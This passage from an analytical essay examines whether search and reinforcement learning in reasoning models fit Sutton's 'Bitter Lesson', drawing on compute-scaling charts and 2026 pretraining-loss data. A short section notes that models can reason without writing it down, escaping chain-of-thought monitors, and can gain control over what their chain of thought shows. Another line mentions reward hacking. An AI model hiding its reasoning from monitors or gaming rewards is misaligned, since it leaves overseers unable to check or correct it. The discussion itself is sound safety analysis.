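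Explicit search of this kind has continued to improve results. AlphaCode, an earlier Google DeepMind system, sampled up to a million programs per problem and chose ten to submit. *Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models* (Samadi, Ficek and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar system at Nvidia, which generates many programs, groups them by behaviour, ranks the groups and takes submissions from them in turn. With this system, gpt-oss-120b became the first model with downloadable weights to reach gold-medal level on the 2025 olympiad. The model had already learned to reason in long chains of thought, and the outer search still improved its results.

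### What search added in games

Brown's belief in inference compute comes from his work on game-playing programs. In 2015 he was on a Carnegie Mellon team whose poker program, Claudico, played 80,000 hands against four leading professionals. It lost by 9.1 big blinds (the larger of the two compulsory bets) per hundred hands. According to Brown, until then developers of poker programs had competed mainly by scaling up their models. He and Tuomas Sandholm turned to planning during play, and their next program beat professionals in 2017.

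Programs that played Go planned with Monte Carlo tree search, which builds a tree of possible continuations. For each position evaluated, a neural network estimates who will win and gives a probability for each possible next move. In each round, the program follows moves that look good or that it has seldom tried, adds a new position to the tree, and evaluates it. It then uses the result to update its estimates for every move that led there. After many rounds, it plays the move it has tried most often.

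AlphaGo spent about 30 seconds on each move. In Sequoia Capital's podcast interview *Noam Brown, Ilge Akkaya & Hunter Lightman of OpenAI's o1 Research Team*, Brown recalls that AlphaGo was noticeably worse than the best humans when it had to move immediately. In his lecture, he similarly says that AlphaGo Zero, its self-taught successor, was superhuman only with search.

Even when the network plays without search, much of its strength comes from the search used in training. AlphaZero, which extended the method to other games, trains by playing against itself. The tree search finds better moves than the network would choose alone, the network learns to predict those moves, and the next search uses the improved network.

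Search and learning can therefore substitute for each other, and *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (Jones, 2021) measured this trade-off in Hex, a game in which two players place tokens on a board and each tries to connect two opposite sides. Jones trained about 200 networks on boards from 3×3 to 9×9 and saved copies as they improved. On the largest board, he then varied the search from 1 to 512 positions. Each tenfold increase in training compute let a program play equally well with about one-fifteenth of the search. Whether more training or more search uses less compute overall depends on how much the program is used, because training happens once and search happens at every move.

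Jones found that, for any one network, more search helped little at first, then a great deal, then little again, so search could make up for a weak network only up to a point. When he increased training compute and let the network grow with it, performance rose steadily until it reached perfect play. A program with twice its opponent's compute won about two-thirds of the games. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) cites similar gains from training compute in the games Connect Four and Pentago.

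Jones points out that the two-thirds figure matches a very simple model in which each player draws as many random numbers as it has units of compute, and the highest number wins. This is best-of-N with a perfect checker. He says the match may be a coincidence, but it suggests that strength in Hex could come from considering more strategies and keeping the best. But Hex has exact rules and a certain winner, so the exchange rate and the simple model may not apply to language.

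### Why tree search failed at DeepSeek

A language model could gain even more from tree search than from repeated sampling. Suppose a problem takes ten steps and the model gets each step right 80% of the time. It gets all ten right only 11% of the time, so a developer who checks only finished answers needs about 9.3 full attempts on average, or 93 steps. A perfect check after each step would let the model redo only the failed steps and finish in 12.5 steps on average.

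The saving depends on checking unfinished work, which DeepSeek failed to do well enough. Guo and colleagues describe how the team prompted a model to divide its reasoning into marked steps, then ran Monte Carlo tree search over those steps, using a separate value model to evaluate partial answers. The team trained both models on the answers the search found, hoping that better models would produce better searches, as in AlphaZero.

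One obstacle was the number of possible continuations. A Go player has at most 361 places to put a stone, while a language model chooses among tens of thousands of tokens, thousands of times in a row. DeepSeek limited how far each point in the tree could branch, but the model then tended to settle on a mediocre line of reasoning and miss better ones outside the limit. The other obstacle was the value model, which guided every step of the search, so its errors affected everything the search produced. DeepSeek found it hard to train one accurate enough for the cycle to keep improving.

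DeepSeek also tried rewarding individual steps. Guo and colleagues report that it is hard to define a step in general reasoning or to tell whether an intermediate step is right. Automatic labels may be unreliable, and human labels are too expensive at scale. Using a model trained to judge steps also leads to reward hacking, and the model needs retraining. Such models did help to rank finished answers and guide a search, but not by enough to justify the extra computation in large-scale training.

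Guo and colleagues say that tree search can improve a language model's answers when a developer already has a good value model. They had difficulty getting search and learning to improve each other. The method that scaled at DeepSeek checks only complete answers and doesn't constrain how the model organises its reasoning. It is less structured than the search in AlphaZero and builds in fewer assumptions about what a step of thought looks like, so it fits Sutton's thesis better.

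The result is also evidence about how o1 works. Soon after the model's release, Nathan Lambert, a researcher who trains language models, argued in Interconnects' *Reverse engineering OpenAI's o1* that it probably generated several candidates for each step and rated them as it went. He cited its high price and the smooth rise in accuracy with inference compute. By December 2024 he had taken the opposite view, arguing in Interconnects' *OpenAI's o1 using "search" was a PSYOP* that one long chain of thought could explain the same behaviour, and that OpenAI could have drawn its compute chart by sorting ordinary answers by length. On this account, the search happens during training, when reinforcement learning explores ways of earning reward.

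OpenAI has not published enough to establish whether o1 uses tree search. But in DeepSeek's comparison, R1 scored 79.8% on the 2024 AIME with single chains of thought, against 79.2% for o1, so a model can reach that level without tree search.

### One long chain of thought

In a single chain of thought, the candidates are the approaches the model tries. The model generates them by continuing the text and evaluates them in the same text, for example by substituting a result back into an equation or identifying a contradiction. The choice is its final answer, and no outside program keeps a list of alternatives.

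This arrangement has an advantage over independent samples because the model has access to its earlier attempts. Suppose a problem has five plausible approaches and only one works. Picking an approach at random each time takes five tries on average, while ruling out those that have failed reduces the average to three. The model can also reuse the sound parts of a failed attempt, which independent sampling doesn't allow.

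DeepSeek compared the two ways of using tokens on 366 problems from 2024 mathematics competitions. R1 solved 61.8%, using an average of 8,793 reasoning tokens per problem. GPT-4o, a non-reasoning model, solved 24.7% with an average of 711. Voting among 16 GPT-4o answers took about 11,400 tokens per problem, more than R1 used, but barely improved GPT-4o's score. Guo and colleagues attribute the gap to R1's ability to build on earlier work and correct itself. That is plausible, but R1 and GPT-4o differ in far more than how they use tokens. A fairer test would compare one long R1 answer with many short R1 answers.

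R1 also reasoned for longer on harder problems, using fewer than 7,000 tokens on simple ones and more than 18,000 on the hardest. A search that stops when it finds a satisfactory candidate would also take longer on hard problems, because they have fewer such candidates. But repetition could also make the reasoning longer, so length alone is weak evidence of search.

In an interview with Sequoia Capital, Hunter Lightman of OpenAI describes written reasoning in which a model recognised it was stuck, stepped back and looked for another route. He had doubted that a model that only predicts the next token would do this. He also recalls a programming problem on which o1 apparently didn't know the standard solution and kept trying until a strange method worked. These are anecdotes, but repeatedly trying alternatives is close to what the definition of search requires.

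Nobody had to write these habits into the training by hand. Interconnects reports that Lambert and his colleagues saw phrases such as "wait, let me check that" become more common when they ran reinforcement learning with rewards only for outcomes for longer than was useful. The best evidence of real evaluation is that o3 tests its fast programs against slow, simple ones, because that comparison doesn't depend on the model's assessment of its own work.

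### Brown's case for a general method

In his Stanford lecture, Brown said that reasoning models give language models a general way to use more inference compute. The methods that let earlier systems think for longer only worked in particular domains. He told Sequoia Capital that Monte Carlo tree search worked in Go but not in poker. Poker players can't see each other's cards, so the value of a position depends partly on what each player believes about the other's hand. A chain of thought doesn't need a board, legal moves or a hand-made tree, so the same model can work on an equation, a program or a chemistry question.

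Brown expects thinking longer to help most on problems whose answers are much easier to verify than to generate. A Sudoku is hard to solve but easy to check, so someone with enough time could try possibilities until one fits. But a person who doesn't know the capital of Bhutan won't find it by thinking for two years. Brown places all problems somewhere between these extremes.

OpenAI's scores are broadly consistent with this. Thinking longer can be tried on many kinds of task, but it improves some much more than others. With one answer per question, accuracy on graduate-level physics questions rose from 59.5% with GPT-4o to 92.8% with o1, while accuracy in biology rose only from 61.6% to 69.2%. Biology questions may depend more on recall, though the two models also differ in their training. On open-ended requests, people preferred o1-preview, an early version of o1, to GPT-4o for mathematics,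 programming and data analysis, but not for some language tasks.

Brown also thinks spending on inference could grow a great deal. He notes that a query to ChatGPT without reasoning cost less than a cent and that safety evaluations usually run on less than $100, while a state could easily spend $10 million on inference for something it wanted. A capability that costs $1 million to produce today might cost $100 a year later. He therefore wants developers to report scores with the compute and time used. His argument is about what people would pay for, and it doesn't establish how much the extra spending would help with a given problem.

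### When longer thinking fails

Tree search keeps counts of what it has explored, and its rules send it back to neglected moves. A chain of thought isn't guaranteed to revisit neglected alternatives. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that R1's chains are sometimes not thorough or get stuck in a mistaken line of reasoning. On the 2024 AIME, R1 averaged 79.8% with one attempt, but at least one of 64 attempts was right on 90.0% of the problems. New attempts found answers that a single chain missed, which would rarely happen if each chain explored the alternatives well.

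Voting raised R1 to 86.7%. Choosing perfectly among the 64 attempts would have solved only one more of the exam's 30 problems. So when any attempt reached the right answer, that answer was usually the most common one. R1's weakness was that individual chains often went wrong on problems it could solve.

More thinking can also do harm, and simple arithmetic shows when. Suppose that each recheck corrects 10% of wrong answers but spoils 5% of right ones. A model that starts at 50% accuracy rises to 52.5% after one recheck, while a model that starts at 80% falls to 78%. Repeated rechecking moves both towards 67%. In general, if $a$ is the chance of repairing a wrong answer and $b$ the chance of spoiling a right one, accuracy moves towards

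$$\frac{a}{a+b}.$$

Extra thinking then lowers the score of any model that is already above that level. Better evaluation raises the level by increasing $a$ or reducing $b$, but extra length does neither. For example, the small models in DeepSeek's early trials wrote longer answers that became repetitive, adding length without evaluation.

Models write more on hard problems, so wrong answers would tend to be long even if every extra token helped. A fair test of whether longer thinking does harm therefore compares answers to the same problem. OpenAI partly did this in its olympiad test of o3 by submitting, for each problem, the 50 answers the model had worked on longest. The gold-medal score suggests that longer answers were not generally worse on those problems, although OpenAI gave no score for 50 randomly chosen answers.

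Drawing more samples also has limits. On biology questions, o1 scored 69.2% with single answers and 68.4% with a vote among 64. OpenAI's voted biology scores for its three models are all multiples of one-nineteenth, so the set probably contains 19 questions and the drop is much less than one question. Using 64 times the computation therefore produced no measurable gain there, but the drop is too small to show that voting did harm. Over the whole science test, voting raised o1-preview from 73.3% to 78.3%, but it raised o1 only from 77.3% to 78.0% because o1's single answers were already better.

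### Reasoning that leaves no text

Another difficulty is that some reasoning never appears in the chain of thought. A model does a large calculation inside its network for every token, and it can solve some problems without writing out any steps. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), by Jeffrey Wang and colleagues, examines what makes models better at solving problems this way. This matters in practice because people who monitor a model by reading its chain of thought can't see reasoning that it doesn't write down.

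Wang and colleagues found that models get better at reasoning without writing out their steps as the perplexity of the base model falls. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next token, so lower perplexity means better prediction. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), argues that most other techniques harness intelligence that comes from training models to predict the next token. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, by the pseudonymous writer draganover (2026), collects further evidence that better prediction reliably increases what models can do without written reasoning.

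Some changes to a model's architecture have the same effect. draganover points to reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is a looped transformer, a network that applies the same layers repeatedly. Such a model can spend more inference compute on a token without writing more text.

Jones's results in Hex would lead one to expect this, since a better-trained network needed less search to reach the same performance. A better-pretrained language model should likewise need less written reasoning. The model may have learned the answer to a question that once required trial and error, or it may compare possibilities internally, and someone reading only the text can't tell which. Neither possibility contradicts Sutton, who names learning alongside search, but either way the length of a chain of thought is a poor measure of how much a model searches.

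The text may also misrepresent the model's actual reasoning. OpenAI reports that reinforcement learning and training on model-written data can increase a model's control over what its chain of thought contains. So when a paragraph discusses two approaches, the model may or may not have compared them. The best test is to edit the text, for example by deleting the rejected approach or altering the check, and see whether the answer changes.

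### Many agents and longer runs

Time limits how long a single chain of thought can be in practice, because the model must write its tokens in order. At 100 tokens per second, ten million tokens take nearly 28 hours. If a hundred copies of the model could divide the work perfectly, they would finish in about 17 minutes. Brown expects this delay to become a bottleneck and presents multi-agent systems, in which several copies work at once, as a way around it. The parallel methods he compares, voting and best-of-N, save time but use compute less efficiently, because the model makes each attempt without information from the others.

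Multi-agent systems can combine search with division of labour. They search when agents pursue rival solutions and another program tests them. If each agent instead writes a different part of one program, they are dividing labour, which may be just as useful but involves no choice among candidates. *An Alien Mind* (Pachocki, September 2026) describes models that collaborate with each other and carry out research projects. How much of that collaboration is search depends on whether anything compares the results.

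In a run that lasts for days, much of the time may go on reading files, waiting for experiments or working through a plan. But the agent can also execute a program, see it fail and try another, so it does not have to rely only on its own judgement to evaluate its work. *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* describes a smaller-scale example, GenCorrect, which generates and corrects programs in a closed loop over several rounds. The developers used it for the 2025 and 2026 olympiads even though both of their models already had specialised training.

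### Which uses are search in Sutton's sense

Best-of-N sampling with a reliable checker is search in the full sense. It applies wherever someone can check an answer, and more computation keeps helping as long as the model has some chance of success. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards also samples answers and checks them, but it then updates the model based on the results. As Lambert argued, the clearest search in a reasoning model's development therefore happens during training.

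Tree search also has all four parts. It supports Sutton's thesis strongly in games but less in language, because DeepSeek couldn't get it to scale there. Voting is search only in a loose sense, since it generates many possibilities without evaluating them, and its results stop improving early.

A long chain of thought can meet the definition of search, as o3's did when it tested one program against another. It doesn't meet it when a model repeats itself or follows its first idea to the end. Premise 2 is therefore right that reasoning models have learned to search on many problems, but wrong if it means that every additional token is search. The chain's main advantage over older methods is its generality, which matters greatly to Sutton, but its main weakness is that the model must evaluate its own ideas unless it can run a test.

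## How steeply performance rises with compute, and for how long

Sutton's claim (a) holds only if results keep improving as computation grows, whether or not a given stretch of thinking counts as search. The claim doesn't specify how fast results must improve, but the rate matters to anyone paying for the computation. Most of the public evidence about the rate comes from a few charts, beginning with the one OpenAI published for o1.

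### Reading o1's chart

OpenAI left the numbers off the compute axes of the reinforcement learning and inference panels, but Ord could still tell that each axis covers almost exactly a hundredfold range. Readers can therefore calculate how many points o1 gained from a hundred times more compute of each kind and compare the two slopes.

The chart doesn't show how much compute either panel starts from, so nobody outside OpenAI can convert its points into dollars or floating-point operations (FLOP), the arithmetic steps researchers count to measure computation.

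The training panel may also mix the effects of reinforcement learning and longer thinking. If o1's answers grew longer during reinforcement learning, as R1-Zero's did, part of the rise came from longer thinking, and reinforcement learning alone improved performance less than the line suggests. OpenAI doesn't give the answer lengths behind the panel. It wrote that the constraints on scaling this method "differ substantially" from those of pretraining, but didn't name them.

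### Ord's exchange rate

Ord's *How Well Does RL Scale?*, published in October 2025, compares the two slopes. In the inference panel, a hundred times more compute raises o1's score from roughly 20% to 80%. Ord finds about the same climb for Claude Sonnet 3.7, Anthropic's first reasoning model, on another version of the AIME, and for several OpenAI models on the puzzle test ARC-AGI-1. For some combinations of model, method and test, however, performance levels off below 80% or rises more slowly.

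In the training panel, o1's accuracy rises only from about 33% to 66% with a hundred times more reinforcement learning. That slope is roughly half as steep as the one in the test-time panel, so going from 20% to 80% would take 10,000 times more compute instead of 100 times more.

The figure depends somewhat on the shape of the curve. On a straight line, 33 points cost two tenfold increases, so 60 points cost 60/33 × 2 = 3.64 of them, which is a factor of about 4,300. But accuracy can't pass 100%, and Ord presumes that the straight stretch is the middle of an S-shaped curve. The usual choice is a logistic curve, on which the log-odds

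$$\ln\frac{A}{1-A}$$

rise in a straight line with the logarithm of compute, where $A$ is accuracy as a fraction. Going from 33% to 66% raises the log-odds by 1.37, and going from 20% to 80% raises them by 2.77. The second climb therefore needs 2.02 times as many tenfold increases, or 4.04, which is a factor of about 11,000.

Ord also checked the rate against a chart from the launch of o3. It shows o1's training over three tenfold increases and o3's over one more, on another version of the AIME, with accuracy rising from about 26% to 88%. The same two calculations can be done with those numbers:

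| Chart | Straight line | Logistic curve |
|---|---|---|
| o1: 33% to 66% with 100 times more compute | 4,300 | 11,000 |
| o3 launch: 26% to 88% with 10,000 times more compute | 7,400 | 4,500 |

*Reinforcement learning compute needed to go from 20% to 80%, as a multiple of the starting amount.*

All four results lie within about a factor of two of 10,000, so Ord's round number is a fair reading of both charts. The charts aren't fully independent, because both include o1.

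For smaller steps, the rule is that a tenfold increase in reinforcement learning improves performance about as much as a threefold increase in thinking. OpenAI's comparison of o1 and o3 fits this rule. The company said that o3 had ten times the training compute of o1, and o1 needs about three times as many tokens to match o3. Ord makes the same comparison between o3 and GPT-5, on the software test SWE-bench and the science questions of GPQA Diamond, and again finds a factor of about three. That would fit the rule if GPT-5 had ten times the reinforcement learning of o3, but Ord has no independent figure for GPT-5's training, so this is weaker evidence.

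Ord suggests that the slope may be shallow because reinforcement learning gives the model so little information. In pretraining, the model learns something from every token, whereas a right-or-wrong check gives it one reward for a whole chain of thought. That reward carries at most one bit of information, and only when success and failure are equally likely. Over a chain of 10,000 tokens, one bit is a ten-thousandth of a bit per token. If the model succeeds only once in a hundred attempts, the reward carries an average of 0.08 bits per answer, because it is nearly always zero, as expected. Ord estimates that reinforcement learning supplies less than a ten-thousandth as much information as next-token prediction for the same compute.

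This explains why reinforcement learning might be inefficient, but we can't use it to predict how steeply performance rises with compute. A bit about whether a proof strategy works may be far more useful to a mathematician than a bit about the next word of a web page, and the same could be true for a model. R1-Zero gained 62 points on the AIME from about 5.3 million answers. At one bit per answer for correctness, that is less than a megabyte of information.

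Ord then compares reinforcement learning with pretraining. Each step from GPT-1 to GPT-4 took about a hundred times more pretraining compute. Citing Jones and Epoch AI, Ord estimates that matching such a step with inference takes about a thousand times more compute. Reinforcement learning needs twice as many tenfold increases as inference, so it would take about a million times more. The million is much less certain than the earlier figure of 10,000, because it combines two rough exchange rates. Jones found that in Hex, ten times more training compute allowed fifteen times less search. At that rate, the thousand would be 225 and the million about 50,000.

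### How much of the gain comes from longer answers

A steeper slope for inference matters more if inference also provided most of the improvement so far. In *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling*, another essay from the same month, Ord tries to separate the gains due to inference from those due to reinforcement learning. He compares Claude Sonnet 3.7 with the October 2024 version of Sonnet 3.5, which he assumes was its base. He draws a line through the reasoning model's scores at different answer lengths. At the older model's answer length, the gap between its score and that line is what reinforcement learning added without extra thinking. The rest of the gain came from answers up to 30 times as long.

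| Test | Gain at equal length (points) | Gain from longer answers (points) | Share from longer answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, hardest level | 6 | 28 | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond | 9 | 15 | 63% |
| OTIS Mock AIME | 4 | 45 | 92% |

Epoch AI researchers Anson Ho and Arden Berg had earlier estimated a roughly even split. They compared the base model with the reasoning model's "no-thinking" mode, which still wrote about twice as much as the base model. Ord's method corrects for this difference, but it covers only one pair of models. If Anthropic improved Sonnet 3.7 in other ways, the gain at equal length also includes those improvements.

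The percentages show where the developer pays for the gain, but not which kind of compute caused it, because reinforcement learning taught the model to make use of a long answer. The older model would probably have gained little from 30 times more tokens. Since the gain depends on learning and thinking time together, the split is less damaging to Sutton's claim than it first appears. It matters mainly for economic reasons, because a developer pays for training once but pays for longer answers every time someone uses the model.

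### Why the first increases were cheap

Reinforcement learning began as such a small part of training that developers could multiply it many times almost for free. Suppose it uses $r$ times as much compute as pretraining. Ten times more of it multiplies the total cost of training by

$$\frac{1+10r}{1+r}.$$

| Reinforcement learning compared with pretraining | Total training compute (pretraining = 1) | Effect on the total of ten times more reinforcement learning |
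|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.01 | × 1.09 |
| 10% | 1.1 | × 1.8 |
| 100% | 2 | × 5.5 |
| 1,000% | 11 | × 9.2 |

Ord uses the first row to illustrate the step from o1 to o3. If reinforcement learning went from 1% of pretraining to 10%, OpenAI paid about a tenth more for training and got an improvement that would otherwise have required three times as many tokens at inference. That is an excellent trade for a company with hundreds of millions of users. The trade gets worse once reinforcement learning equals pretraining, because the next tenfold increase multiplies the total training budget by 5.5, and the one after that multiplies it by more than nine again.

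Developers publish few figures on the share. Epoch AI gathered most of the early ones in May 2025:

| Model | Reinforcement learning compared with pretraining |
|---|---|
| Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning | under 0.01% |
| Nvidia's Llama-Nemotron Ultra | under 1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | about 20% |

Phi-4 and Llama-Nemotron had a head start because their developers had already fine-tuned them on reasoning written by o3-mini and R1, respectively. The figure for R1 uses the early estimate of $1 million. Using DeepSeek's own total of $294,000 would lower it to about 5% of the roughly $6 million spent on pretraining.

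At the launch of Grok 4 in July 2025, xAI showed a chart suggesting that reinforcement learning had used about as much compute as pretraining. Ord thought in October that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic hadn't quite reached that point but were probably close. He estimated that reinforcement learning compute had by then grown about a millionfold while at most doubling the cost of training. Another millionfold increase would multiply the total cost of training by nearly a million. For Grok 4, Ord calculates that this would mean replacing each of the 200,000 chips xAI used with five new data centres as large as the original, and using five years of the world's electricity.

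### A forecast of slower growth

o3 appeared four months after o1 with ten times the reasoning compute. Epoch AI argued in May 2025 that if developers kept up that pace, reinforcement learning would use as much compute as the largest training runs within about a year. After that, it argued, reinforcement learning compute could grow only as fast as training compute in general, around fourfold a year.

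A tenfold increase every four months is a thousandfold increase a year, so the forecast implied a very large change. On Ord's reading of o1's chart, each tenfold increase adds about 16.5 points in the middle of the AIME's score range. At that rate, growing compute a thousandfold each year would add about 50 points a year, while growing it fourfold would add only about 10.

Epoch AI cautioned that progress could slow sooner than it forecast, because developers might run out of suitable hard problems before they ran out of chips, or need so many trial runs that research cost more than training. Its forecast covered only compute, and it added that models could go on improving quickly after compute growth slowed if most of the progress had come from better data and algorithms. Judging by Grok 4, one developer seems to have reached the predicted point within two months of the forecast.

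Capabilities don't show a comparable slowdown in the following ten months. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one scale, Epoch AI gives o3 a score of 147 in April 2025, GPT-5 Pro 150 in October, and GPT-5.4 Pro almost 159 in March 2026. That is about 13 points a year over the whole period. The rate was about 7 points a year before October and 20 after, but these half-year rates are unreliable because individual scores are uncertain by about two points.

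The longer record also fits the view that reasoning models sped up progress. Epoch AI found that the best score on a general index rose almost twice as fast over two years as over the two before, with the change in April 2024. OpenAI announced o1 five months later, so reasoning models can't have started the acceleration unless the estimated date is off. A further analysis by Epoch AI found acceleration on three measures, all weighted towards programming and mathematics, where a program can check the answers. Progress on another test, WeirdML V2, didn't accelerate in the same way, though the test had only about a year of data from before reasoning models. This pattern is what one would expect if reinforcement learning were responsible, and it also suggests that the gains are narrower than a general index implies.

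### Epoch AI's reply to Ord

In February 2026, Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* responded to Ord. It accepts that on tasks a model can already solve with enough thinking, more inference often seems to use compute more efficiently than more reinforcement learning. It also accepts that when reinforcement learning makes new tasks possible, it does so largely by letting the model use longer outputs. It disputes the 10,000 figure and the idea that the cost of long answers will last.

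The 10,000 figure depends on slopes that Ord estimated from a few data points on charts with unnumbered axes. Small errors in the slopes can change the figure greatly because they affect the exponent. If each end of the 33-to-66 climb is off by three points, the straight-line estimate could be as low as 1,200 or as high as 28,000. The o3 chart makes these extremes less likely, but it comes from the same company and covers the same kind of mathematics exam.

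The slope also depends on the method. Epoch AI cites a comparison at much smaller scale in which an improved reinforcement learning method had more than twice the slope of GRPO. It adds that OpenAI had little reason to economise on reinforcement learning while it was such a small part of the cost, and that methods, training tasks and environments had probably improved a good deal since. If the slope doubled, a gain that had required 10,000 times more compute would require only 100 times more, and the slope for reinforcement learning would match the slope for inference in o1's chart. However, this objection also weakens the support for Sutton's claim, because it relies on better ideas to improve the return on compute.

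Epoch AI compared how many tokens models needed to score about 27% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics. In April 2025, o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens at its high setting, while in December GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million at its low setting. GPT-5.2's tokens cost more, so the total cost fell only about threefold in eight months, or roughly fivefold a year. Epoch AI estimates, very roughly, that the cost of reaching a given level of performance generally falls five- to tenfold a year. At the fastest rate, a task that first becomes possible at $50,000 would cost $500 two years later.

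The saving comes from cheaper chips, smaller models trained to imitate the reasoning of larger ones, and models that learn to reason more briefly. Epoch AI warns that small models trained by imitation seem more brittle and do disproportionately well on benchmarks, so the trend may overstate the saving on real work.

This is a good answer to Ord's worry about a permanent burden on users. But a developer who wants the best result available today still has to multiply compute for each further gain. The answer does bring Ord's view closer to Sutton's, since *The Bitter Lesson* starts from falling costs. Sutton meant the falling price of computation, though, and much of this saving comes from using less computation.

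### The view from late 2026

Grok 4 is still an unusually informative data point because leading developers seldom say how they divide their training compute. Two more recent statements give some idea of scale. Lambert (2026), in *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training*, compares the resources now needed for frontier post-training (all training after pretraining, including reinforcement learning) with those needed for pretraining at the beginning of 2023. Most Claude models released in 2026 used less than 10²⁶ FLOP in training, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). Epoch AI had already put the largest training runs above that level in May 2025. If Anthropic's figure includes reinforcement learning, another thousandfold increase in reinforcement learning compute can't explain the strength of its recent models.

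Since early 2026 it has also become harder to tell what reinforcement learning contributes, because pretraining is improving quickly again. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, published the company's figures for log-perplexity, also called pretraining loss. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". Given the first three words, the model assigns a probability to "chocolate". Log-perplexity is calculated by taking the negative natural logarithm of the probability assigned to each token in a text and averaging the results. A lower number means better prediction.

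GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, and OpenAI has since trained models below 0.8, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). A loss of 0.91 corresponds to a typical probability of 40% for the right token, and a loss of 0.76, the level at which OpenAI's models began to produce groundbreaking mathematics, corresponds to 47%. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), from the evaluation organisation METR, fits two straight lines to the published models. The loss of base models fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast.

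For the years before 2026, these figures strengthen the case for reinforcement learning. Pretraining loss doesn't depend on the reinforcement learning stage, as Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, points out, so it offers a way to hold the base model roughly constant. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that follows the chip and AI industries, reports that OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same base model, GPT-4o. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a summary of Kaplan's article, lists these values, with AECI as the measure of capability:

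| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

Loss hardly changed between GPT-4o and o3, but capability rose by 22 points. GPT-4.5, a larger non-reasoning model with clearly lower loss, gained only 10. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), a post on the blog Don't Worry About the Vase, similarly attributes almost all of OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 to post-training and reasoning. This evidence rules out a better base model as the main cause, but it doesn't rule out better training data, better methods or longer answers.

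In the table, the step to o1 added 15.5 points, and o3's tenfold increase in reinforcement learning compute added 6.5. At o3's rate of gain, the fourfold yearly growth in compute that Epoch AI forecast would add about 4 points a year. Epoch AI's index rose by about 13 points a year after o3. The two indexes may not have quite the same scale, but the gap is large enough to suggest that either compute for reinforcement learning grew faster than forecast or other factors contributed much of the gain.

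In 2026, the effects of better pretraining and reinforcement learning are severely confounded. GPT-4.5 scored 10 points higher with a loss 0.028 lower. If every fall of that size added 10 points, the decline in loss since February would alone add more than 50 points a year, several times the fastest rate at which the frontier has ever risen. One pair of models is a poor basis for this estimate, and the ratio evidently doesn't hold over larger differences in loss. But the calculation shows that better pretraining could plausibly account for most of the recent progress, so crediting the gains of 2026 to reinforcement learning requires a comparison at equal loss.

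Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimated how much of the progress in models whose parameters anyone can download didn't depend on lower pretraining loss. He took 19 reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026, measured the loss of each one's base model, and fitted a formula that predicts the Epoch Capabilities Index from the loss and the release date. At a fixed loss, scores rose by 6.9 points a year, about half (35% to 75%) of the 13.3 points a year gained by the best open models. That half includes gains from longer thinking, better recipes and imitation of stronger models as well as reinforcement learning compute, so it is a rough upper limit on what reinforcement learning compute contributed. Ivanov doesn't know whether the result carries over to closed models.

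The acceleration could also be partly an artefact. Don't Worry About the Vase reports that Ord suspects this, that OpenAI acknowledges testing on little text, and that a change in how the models split text into tokens may have affected the comparison. OpenAI also tested its models on its own code, and newer models train on more code, which could exaggerate the acceleration. This last worry is less serious because Ivanov found that the kind of text made little difference for open models.

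In October 2025, Ord wrote that developers might have lost the ability to turn more compute into more intelligence, since pretraining had stalled and reinforcement learning was nearing its limit. His claim about pretraining was a fair description of OpenAI at the time, but the 2026 figures show that it is now out of date. They don't show that compute restarted progress in pretraining, because OpenAI plotted loss against release dates. Raschka would like to see the same chart with training compute on the horizontal axis.

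### Does a logarithmic gain "scale arbitrarily"?

In all of these measurements that plot performance against compute, each equal gain in performance requires multiplying compute by the same factor. This should still count as scaling in Sutton's sense, because his own examples behaved in much the same way. A chess program that looks one move further ahead has to examine several times as many positions, so the depth of Deep Blue's search also grew with the logarithm of its computation.

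Sutton's argument also supplies what a logarithmic gain needs, which is exponential growth in compute. If the compute available for the same money grows by a factor of $g$ each year, then accuracy after $t$ years is

$$A = A_0 + b\,t\log_{10} g,$$

where $A_0$ is the starting accuracy and $b$ the gain from each tenfold increase. The logarithm cancels the exponential, and accuracy rises by the same amount every year until the test runs out of room. So a gain that is linear in the logarithm of compute does satisfy claim (a), for as long as the line holds and the price keeps falling.

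The yearly gain may be small, however. If the price of computation halves every two years, the same budget will buy a hundred times more inference after about 13 years, and 10,000 times more reinforcement learning after about 27. Reasoning models improved far faster than that from 2024 to 2025 because developers increased their spending from almost nothing and improved their methods. Those two years are therefore weak evidence about the slow effect of cheaper computation that Sutton describes.

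The word "arbitrarily" also goes well beyond the measured range. OpenAI's charts cover a hundredfold increase in inference compute and a ten-thousandfold increase in reinforcement learning compute. They show no sign of a plateau below a perfect score, but two nearly straight lines on one kind of mathematics problem can't rule one out with more compute.

The shallow slope is a bigger problem for claim (b). A team that gains 16 points on such an exam by building in useful knowledge has matched the effect of a tenfold increase in reinforcement learning. That increase adds almost nothing to the total budget when reinforcement learning is 1% of it, but raises the total to 5.5 times the original when it is half. In 2024, general methods could therefore overtake their rivals cheaply. At the scale of Grok 4, the same advantage takes either a great deal of money or several years of falling prices,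 and in the meantime the hand-built system may be better value.

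## How much of the gain came from new training recipes

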